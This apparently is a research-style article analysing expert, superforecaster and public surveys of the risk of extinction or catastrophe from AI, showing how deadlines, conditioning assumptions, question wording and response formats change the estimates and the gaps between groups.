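Multiplying the 5% by the chance of HLMI by 2100 could therefore give an answer that is too high or too low. Someone who thinks HLMI is 80% likely by 2100 would get 4%, but if they expect half of the bad outcomes to come after 2100, the right answer is 2%. But if they think earlier HLMI is more dangerous, they should use a figure above 5% for HLMI that arrives this century.

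The chance of HLMI by a given date is also hard to get from ESPAI. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents in how many years HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, but told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI forecasts are therefore conditional on that assumption. A respondent who fears that a nuclear war or a global ban on AI research might prevent HLMI should have left that risk out of their answer, and anyone using the answer in the formula needs to account for it separately.

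Respondents also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist in this sense while hardly anyone uses it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who were asked for probabilities put the arrival of HLMI much later than those who were asked for a number of years. The chance of HLMI we use in the formula therefore depends on which half of the sample it comes from.

### What if human-level AI arrives by 2070?

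The XPT's follow-up survey is one of the few in which the same people gave estimates with and without an assumption about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute used two assumptions, both with a date of 2070. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. The other was transformative AI (TAI), which the Institute defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

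These are the medians of the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who took part. Their estimates without a built-in assumption are lower than the full XPT sample's.

| Assumption | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| TAI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
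| TAI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The Institute concluded that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimates for 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assume AGI or TAI. But the questions with that assumption covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, and superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for that in the main tournament. The whole increase could therefore have come from including other causes. Including other causes may also explain the AI experts' 6%, which equals the median that all the XPT's experts gave for extinction from any cause.

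The comparison between 2100 and 2200 doesn't have this problem, since only the deadline changes. Extending the deadline by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the AI experts' only from 6% to 7% with AGI, and from 3% to 5% with TAI, so the ratio between the groups fell to about two. In the main tournament, too, superforecasters put more of the risk later.

The deadline also matters when comparing the superforecasters' estimate with ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline. If an extra century also tripled the superforecasters' original 0.38%, their estimate would be about 1.1%, and ESPAI's 5% would be four to five times as high instead of 13 times. This calculation is rough because the tripling comes from people who were assuming AGI or TAI and answering a question about extinction from any cause.

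### Sceptics and concerned experts over 1,000 years

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and 11 concerned participants, who were likely to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

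The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined narrowly as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians were still about 170-fold apart, and the highest sceptic estimate (2%) was below the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%). Because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, this ratio doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and AI safety researchers are in general. The project is more useful for studying how changing the question affects the gap between groups.

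Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public attention had made a slowdown of AI research seem more likely. A question about "unimpeded" development would have excluded the chance of a slowdown, so that person might have stayed near 60%.

Assuming that powerful AI will exist would have made little difference to the gap between the two groups. The sceptics thought powerful AI by 2100 was 90% likely, and the concerned group 88%. If less capable AI poses no existential risk, we can divide each group's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI. This raises the sceptics' median to 0.13% and the concerned group's to about 23%, which leaves the ratio at about 170.

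The groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years (extinction, a halving of the population, or very low average well-being). Either the broader outcomes or the longer deadline could explain the smaller gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about intermediate cases, which help to separate the two effects.

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Fold difference |
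|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 170 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes | 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Broadening the outcome and extending the deadline both narrowed the gap, but broadening the outcome narrowed it more. With the deadline fixed at 2100, asking about any bad outcome instead of existential catastrophe cut the ratio from 170 to 4.6. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years then cut it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving counts the same, the broader outcome accounts for about three quarters of the narrowing. That share might be different if we extended the deadline first, because sceptics who expect slow change might also give a much higher probability to extinction over 1,000 years.

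Counting more kinds of bad outcome brought the two groups' totals closer together, but the groups were worried about different outcomes and still disagreed about extinction. The concerned group's median for extinction that AI causes intentionally by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics gave the higher estimate for a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, at 4% against 2%. That 4% is about half of their 7.6% for any bad outcome by 2100.

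The groups also expected the bad outcomes at different times.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

After 2100, the sceptics were the more pessimistic group. This is partly because a person who expects disaster this century has less probability left for later ones. But assuming humanity reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the medians still imply a higher risk over the following century for the sceptics (about 13%) than for the concerned group (about 5%). The exact size of this gap isn't very meaningful, because medians don't have to add up. The sceptics' three medians, for example, add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole 1,000 years was 30%.

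One sceptic said that his view of the risk would be very different "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". He thought it would take longer than others expected to develop superintelligent AI, longer again for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to kill everyone. Other sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need humans even after AI could do 95% of them, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. Some thought people might choose not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The sceptics' median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used was about 20%, against 4% for the concerned group.

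These arguments explain why the two groups could agree about powerful AI by 2100 but differ by four centuries on when it would displace humans as the main force in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long delay that the sceptics expect between the two events as a subject for further research. In survey comparisons, an assumption such as "HLMI exists" may not remove much of the disagreement, because it leaves open how long displacement would take. A question that assumed AI had already displaced humans might remove more.

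The same assumption can raise some people's estimates and lower others'. The project's participants also considered economic growth above 15% in a year by 2070, which is essentially the TAI assumption from the XPT's follow-up survey. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make them think an existential catastrophe was more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw fast growth as evidence that AI was dangerously powerful, and others saw it as evidence that people had learned to control it.

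### Slow and rapid AI progress

For LEAP's 2026 forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI would be to cause a catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, in scenarios with different rates of AI progress. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The experts' medians follow.

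| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The assumed speed of progress matters most for the earliest deadline. In the slow scenario, very capable AI does not exist before 2030 and so cannot cause a catastrophe by then, but it still has 70 years to arrive before 2100. The deadline also matters less when progress is rapid, since moving it from 2030 to 2100 raises the estimate 25-fold in the slow scenario and ten-fold in the rapid one. Changing both the deadline and the scenario produces a 125-fold difference between the lowest and highest figures in the table, although both come from the same panel and concern the same outcome. That is almost twice the 66-fold range between the headline estimates of the different groups.

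Respondents should therefore give a higher estimate when a question assumes rapid progress than when it assumes nothing about the pace of progress. The size of the difference depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. For example, someone who agrees with the medians for 2100 and sees a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress should give an unconditional estimate of 4%. If they were certain of rapid progress, they should give 10%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

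The assumed pace of progress also changes how much of the total risk comes from AI. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If extinction or disempowerment follows a similar pattern, the any-cause question at the 2026 summit would overstate the risk from AI by a factor of about 1.5 for respondents who expect rapid progress and more than three for those who expect slow progress.

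LEAP's figures also suggest that its experts are less worried than the XPT's AI experts were. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the pace of progress. LEAP's experts gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress. Since they gave a lower figure for slow progress, their unconditional estimate should be below 10%, unless they think an intermediate pace is the most dangerous. The difference in wording should have made LEAP's figure higher, so it can't explain why the XPT's figure was higher. The gap may instead come from who the experts were or from the four years between the surveys.

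## What happened when machine learning researchers were given different wordings at random?

When two surveys produce different estimates, it is usually hard to tell whether the respondents or the questions caused the difference, because both changed. A survey team can separate the two effects by randomly assigning different wordings to its respondents. The groups who see each wording then differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the reason.

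### Three versions of the extinction question

For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment and gave each respondent one. About half saw the general question, which concerns "future AI advances". A quarter saw a version with a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

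Earlier in the survey, nearly everyone had also answered the long-run question, whose five outcomes were extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. They therefore gave two estimates of something like extinction. The 2022 round included all of these questions except the 100-year version, but far fewer people took part.

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
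|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 14% | – | 5% | 48% |
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 9.0% | – | 5% | 38% |

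The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread.

Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean estimate from 16.2% to 14.4%, a change in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, but the drop in the share answering 10% or more, from 47% to 41%, is harder to attribute to chance. The mean fell only slightly either because these researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century or because many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

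For someone answering in October 2023, the next 100 years ended in 2123, not long after the XPT's deadline of 2100. With these similar deadlines, the machine learning researchers' median is still 5%, 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. By the rough estimate in the previous section, asking the superforecasters about a longer period would shrink the ratio to four or five. The two results are compatible if machine learning researchers see little additional risk after the next century and superforecasters see a lot.

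### Why did loss of control get the highest estimate?

The loss-of-control question covers only some of the extinction scenarios that the general question covers. It leaves out deliberate misuse, for example, so its estimates should be no higher. But in 2023 its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions, but the two groups' answers can't both reflect the same consistent set of beliefs unless the difference is due to chance.

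The doubling of the median has a lot to do with rounding. People tend to answer in round numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to the survey's critics, lists eight medians for extinction-like outcomes from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, all exactly 5% or 10%. If answers cluster at those two numbers with few in between, the median is 10% when just over half of respondents answer 10% or more, and 5% when just under half do. In 2023, the share answering 10% or more was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the general question, on opposite sides of 50%.

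Suppose 47 out of 100 people answer 10% or more, and the rest answer 5% or less. The median is 5%. If four people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

The median can also stay the same when answers change a lot. On the long-run question, the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median stayed at 5% because both shares were below half. A two-fold difference between ESPAI medians, or no difference, is therefore weak evidence about how much respondents' beliefs changed.

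Rounding doesn't explain the gap between the means, though, and chance probably doesn't either. To check for chance, we can calculate the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far apart two random groups' means would typically be if the wording had no effect:

- Standard error = √(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points, but with only about 150 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that big about 8% of the time. The same question got the higher mean in both years, from different respondents, so the effect is probably real.

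One explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. "Future AI advances" could mean almost anything, but stories about an AI that nobody can control are familiar, and it is easy to picture how they end. Psychologists call the resulting error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it.

Another possibility is that some respondents misread the question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control" advanced AI "causing" extinction or disempowerment, and a hurried reader might take the inability for granted and estimate only what would follow from it. Someone who thinks that loss of control is 30% likely, and that it would lead to extinction or disempowerment 40% of the time, should answer 12%, but would answer 40% if they misread the question this way. A small number of such mistakes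 would be enough to produce the result. If one respondent in ten misread the question and answered 50% on average, while everyone else answered as the general group did, the mean would rise by 3.4 points.

ESPAI's results fit both explanations. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they take the survey, which should catch the most common misreadings but could easily miss one that affects a tenth of respondents.

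### Why did "extremely bad" get the lowest mean?

In 2023, the mean answer to the long-run question was 9.0%, while the pooled answers to all three versions of the extinction question averaged 16.6%. We would expect the long-run question to get the highest estimates, since it seems to name a broader outcome and it assumes HLMI. The respondents were almost entirely the same people, so neither the choice of respondents nor chance can explain a gap this large.

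The long-run question was also the only one that asked respondents to divide 100% among five options. People's probability estimates tend towards an even split across the options a question lists, which psychologists call partition dependence. With five options, an even split gives "extremely bad" 20%. The extinction questions list only one outcome, but it either happens or doesn't, so an even split gives it 50%. Partition dependence could therefore raise answers to both types of question and still leave the long-run answers lower.

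A simple model shows how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose people's answers are a weighted average of an even split and what they actually believe, where w is the weight on the even split:

- General question: 16.2% = w × 50% + (1 − w) × belief
- Long-run question: 9.0% = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

Subtracting one line from the other gives w = 24% and an average belief of about 5.5%. So if partition dependence explained the whole gap, the even split would make up about a quarter of each answer, and both means would greatly overstate what respondents believe.

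That can't be true of everyone. With a weight of 24%, even someone who thought extinction was impossible would answer 12% to the general question, but more than half of respondents answered less than 10%. The pull would have to be strong for some people and weak or absent for others.

The 2022 results are a bigger problem for this explanation. The long-run question had the same five options that year, but its mean was 14%, only 1.7 points below the general question's 15.7%. In the model, this gives a weight of about 6%. There is no obvious reason why the pull of an even split would become four times as strong in fourteen months. The general question's 2022 mean comes from only 149 people and could be off by about 3.5 points either way, so the true gap that year may have been larger, but probably not as large as in 2023.

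The mean answer to the general question was about 16% in both years, while the mean answer to the long-run question fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues found that the average probability of "extremely good" outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents were moving towards the middle options rather than simply becoming more optimistic.

A change in the survey may have contributed to the drop in the mean from 14% to 9%. The 2023 round added questions about a range of AI risks, and half of the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. This might have made "on balance bad" seem a more natural answer than "extremely bad". But if the other half still averaged 14%, this half would have had to average about 4% to produce an overall mean of 9%. That would be a very large effect for a few extra questions, so they probably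 don't explain the whole drop.

Having to share out 100% could also limit the highest answers. Someone who gives extinction 50% on the general question doesn't have to say what else might happen. On the long-run question, they have to divide the other 50% among four other futures, and may decide that those deserve more. The two sets of answers do differ most at the high end. Only about one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more, while at least a quarter gave 19% or more on the general question.

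There are also legitimate reasons for someone to give the long-run question a lower answer:

- They may think disempowerment would be only "on balance bad", or even good, if the AI systems in charge treated people well. In that case "extremely bad" isn't broader than extinction or disempowerment after all.
- They may expect less capable AI to cause the disaster before HLMI exists. If HLMI arrives, humanity must have avoided that disaster, so assuming HLMI lowers the risk.

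The possibility of an earlier disaster can't explain much of the gap unless people doubt that HLMI will ever exist. Someone whose estimates match the two means (16.2% overall and 9.0% given HLMI) and who is 90% sure that HLMI will eventually exist would have to believe that, without HLMI, AI would have an 81% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment. If they gave HLMI only a 50% chance of existing, that figure would be a more believable 23%.

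Finally, every respondent saw the long-run question early in the survey and the extinction question at the end. Respondents might have become more worried after thinking about advanced AI for 15 minutes. AI Impacts could test this by reversing the order for half the sample.

### Larger effects in forecasts of AI progress

Mean answers to the three versions of the extinction question ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, so the highest was about 1.3 times the lowest. Including the long-run question raises that ratio to about 2.2. ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match humans changed even more when Grace and colleagues changed the question.

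Some respondents forecast when HLMI would be possible, and others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task, as HLMI requires, should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in every round respondents expected it decades later. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

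| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, one group forecast HLMI in 24 years, while the other forecast full automation in 93 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ so much, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. The full automation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could have made them more cautious about all jobs.

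Some people may also have thought about when companies would replace their workers, although both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". This mistake is easy to make, since even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), writes about the survey as if full automation required "economic deployment" as well as capability.

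The form of the answer also mattered. Respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in their combined forecasts.

One change of wording hardly affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they showed half of the respondents an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models.

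These results suggest that the extinction estimates were fairly stable because the three versions of the question were so alike. They had the same outcome and percentage scale, and differed only in a few words about the cause or the deadline. The versions of the timeline questions differed more, either in what respondents had to think about first or in the form of their answers. Similar changes to the extinction question might shift its estimates just as much, but ESPAI's researchers haven't tested this.

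### The dispute over ESPAI's wording

After the 2023 results came out, several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

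His objection to the assumption of HLMI applies to the long-run question but not to the three extinction questions, which don't mention HLMI. The general question's median of 5% therefore doesn't depend on that assumption. If the assumption had inflated people's estimates, the long-run question should have had a high mean, but it had the lowest.

Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to test. He thinks the survey is about how much we should worry, when researchers should be carefully analysing each risk, and he doubts that most respondents do this analysis before answering. Random wordings can't settle this, because every version raises the idea of extinction with people who may never have considered it and requires them to enter a number.

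Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that it leaves unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. His criticism is fair for the general question, which would cover anything from a rogue AI to an engineered virus. But the loss-of-control version gives part of a mechanism, and respondents who saw it gave higher estimates, so more detail might have raised the estimates.

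Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responded that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should do so. In the October 2025 reply, AI Impacts also argued that the results were robust because the median answer was 5% or 10% on each of four different questions about similar outcomes. It added that if one random group gives a median of 5% for the next 100 years, the median researcher must see a risk of at least 5% over all time.

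That argument is sound, apart from sampling error, because the groups were random samples of the same respondents. But it shows only that small changes in wording have little effect on the 5% figure. The agreement between the four medians is also weak evidence, because respondents round their answers, which makes any median in this range likely to be 5% or 10%. The four means differ more, ranging from 9.0% to 19.4%.

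The reply also addresses whether people who answer 5% really mean something much smaller, such as 0.01%. In another survey, people gave far lower estimates when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts argues that someone who had a tiny probability in mind but felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they meant tiny probabilities too.

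This is a good argument against simple rounding. Someone who believes 0.3% might enter 0% or 1%, but both are below 5%, so the median would be the same. The argument is weaker if people have no definite number in mind and enter a percentage that sounds low. For them, 5% might mean little more than "unlikely", and a different scale could lead them to a very different number. ESPAI can't rule this out, because nobody answered the extinction question on another numerical scale.

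AI Impacts is more willing to concede that the outcome it asked about is unclear. It included disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, so it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents described other outcomes in their comments. It adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, so even a reader who knows the definition could be misled by a headline about extinction.

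ESPAI's random wordings can't show how much of its gap with the XPT comes from including disempowerment. AI Impacts could find out by giving some respondents a version that asks about extinction alone. The 2023 sample was large enough for this. With 1,321 people answering the general question and about 650 answering the new one, the standard error of the difference would be around 1.1 percentage points, so a drop of more than about two points would be statistically significant. If extinction alone made up half of the general question's 16.2%, the drop would be about eight points.

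### Earlier and later rounds

The long-run question was first asked in 2016, when the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to 524 researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2%. Both surveys drew on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues' wording was not identical. The median was 5% again in 2022, so researchers may have become less worried and then more worried, or the different wording may have lowered the 2019 answers. A modest change in the answers could also have moved the median from one round number to another.

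AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the December 2024 round, in which the general question's median reached 10%. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% for that question but doesn't report the other two versions separately. Across all three versions, it reports a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents answering 10% or more and 26% answering 25% or more.

Although the median doubled, the general question's mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, or by about an eighth. Pooling the three versions in the same way for 2023 gives a mean of 16.6%, with about 47% of respondents answering 10% or more. That share rose by about four percentage points, to more than half. If the answers in 2024 were about as spread out as in 2023, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the pooled means roughly 3% of the time. Researchers had probably become more worried, but by much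 less than the doubled median suggests.

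## How much does the response format change the answer?

ESPAI has asked about extinction only in percentages. When the Forecasting Research Institute had members of the public read some examples of rare events and then answer in the form "1 in X", their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The experiment was part of the XPT's public survey. The Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them for percentages. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that it then went back to the same people with a list of ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person ever dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1-in-X". These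 are the medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | Fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who retell this result sometimes mix up the two rows and compare the 2% for AI with the 1 in 15 million for any cause. This gives a 300,000-fold drop, half the correct figure.

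Within a single group, the estimate for AI fell about 600,000-fold, from 2% to 1 in 30 million, while the headline estimates of the different groups span only a 66-fold range. With eight billion people alive, that fall reduces the expected number of deaths from 160 million to about 270.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, at 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats, but no stable idea of how big any of the threats are.

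### What caused the fall?

The Institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The respondents were also answering for the second time. Someone who is asked the same question again and given new information about rare events may well suspect that their first answer was too high.

To separate these effects, the Institute could recruit new people and randomly assign each to one of four versions of the question, which combine each scale with each choice about examples (a crossed design). The existing results cover two of the four versions.

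| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Unknown |
| "1 in X" | Unknown | 1 in 30 million |

If the scale caused the whole fall, people who answered in percentages would still say about 2% after reading the examples. If the examples caused it all, people who filled in "1 in X" without seeing them would say about 1 in 50. Each might also cause part of the fall. For instance, the examples alone might lower the median 1,000-fold, to 0.002%, and the scale alone might lower it 600-fold, to 1 in 30,000, which would multiply to the full 600,000-fold fall. Or neither might have much effect alone, because people need the examples to think of tiny probabilities and the "1 in X" scale to write them down easily.

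This experiment wouldn't need a larger sample than the original one. Splitting 912 people four ways puts 228 in each group. Suppose the standard deviation of the answers within each group is three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two groups' averages, measured in powers of ten, would then be 3 × √(2 ÷ 228), or about 0.28. Even a ten-fold effect, which is 1 on this scale, would be more than three times the standard error.

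The examples should vary too. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter suggested showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and showing others common events as "1 in X", with nothing rarer than a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the second group gave higher estimates, the choice of examples would matter more than the scale.

### Do percentages inflate small risks?

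Most of the percentages people see in daily life are between 5% and 95%, such as a party's chance of winning an election. Odds like "1 in a million" tend to come up in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% on one scale and 1 in a million on the other, and mean the same thing by both. Few people would think, unprompted, to write 1 in 30 million as a percentage, which takes five zeros after the decimal point.

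Karger thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his account, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%, which is three times the median estimate in the 2023 ESPAI.

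Research on probability judgments also gives some reason to expect inflated answers. According to a summary in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Part of the explanation is what Baron and colleagues (2014) called an end-of-scale effect. Someone whose careful estimate would be 1% can answer at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high, so careless answers err further upwards than downwards.

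Errors of this kind raise the mean much more than the median. The end-of-scale effect could therefore help explain why ESPAI's mean is about 16% when its median is 5%. But it can't easily explain a public median of 2% if most people really believe something like 1 in 30 million, because more than half of respondents would have to err upwards. A general reluctance to write numbers near zero could explain that median, because it would raise nearly everyone's answer.

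### Did the examples pull the answers down?

The other explanation is anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. People shown a list that runs down to freak events may assume that the answer belongs near the bottom. The two medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are both within a factor of three of the listed odds that a newborn becomes president, which is very close for a list that starts at 1 in 2.

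The Institute checked whether the list of examples influenced answers by giving the public a new list without the rarest ones. Several people chose the lowest probability that was left, Karger told 80,000 Hours. Their answers therefore depend on where the list stops. If it stopped at lightning, a person who answered this way would say 1 in 300,000. If it went on to 1 in 30 million, their estimate would be 100 times lower, though their view of AI hadn't changed. They are giving a ranking, roughly "less likely than anything you have mentioned", which the Institute records as a probability. Karger said he wasn't sure whether these respondents were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

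Examples can also raise people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a given American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. Her first guess, made on the "1 in X" scale, was at least 20 times too low, and the example corrected most of the error. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said the Institute didn't yet know whether examples help on average.

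The risk of death by lightning is also much easier to estimate than the risk of extinction from AI. Rodriguez could compare two causes of death that occur every year, but nobody can look up how often a new technology drives the species that invented it extinct. Knowing the odds of a lightning strike helps a respondent understand what 1 in 300,000 means, but gives them no information about AI.

It isn't clear that anyone can reliably use numbers this small. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam investigated whether people can distinguish extremely small probabilities. Players made choices that carried a slight risk of losing all their points and their cash bonus. The smallest risk in the two experiments was 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million.

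Both distortions are plausible, and they work in opposite directions, so the experiment doesn't show that the public's true estimate is either 1 in 30 million or 2%. It does show that the 2% depends on the response format. That matters because the 2% is close to what the XPT's specialists said, and a reader could easily take the match as a sign that the public and specialists hold similar beliefs.

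### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers as much?

The Institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when Karger said in an interview that it might. Readers of the tournament's results have argued about what would happen. One asked whether the experts' high estimates could be "merely an anchoring bias artifact". This reader noted that people often cite the median of about 2% among AI experts as a reason to take the risk seriously, and wondered whether the same experts might have said 1 in 50,000, which is 1,000 times lower, if asked in that format.

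An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. They had considered many framing effects when they designed the tournament, but had spent little time on this one. The employee still expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on these topics and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than the average graduate.

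The critic agreed but thought this settled very little, because an effect of nearly six orders of magnitude (powers of ten) can shrink a lot and still be enormous. If superforecasters' estimates fell by only three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, everything the employee had said would be true.

Comparisons between groups depend on whether one group's estimates would fall further than the other's. The table applies hypothetical falls to the XPT's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

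| Fall for AI experts | Fall for superforecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters | Fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 263,000 | 8 |
| 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 263,000 | 0.8 |
| Ten-fold | None | 0.3% | 0.38% | 0.8 |

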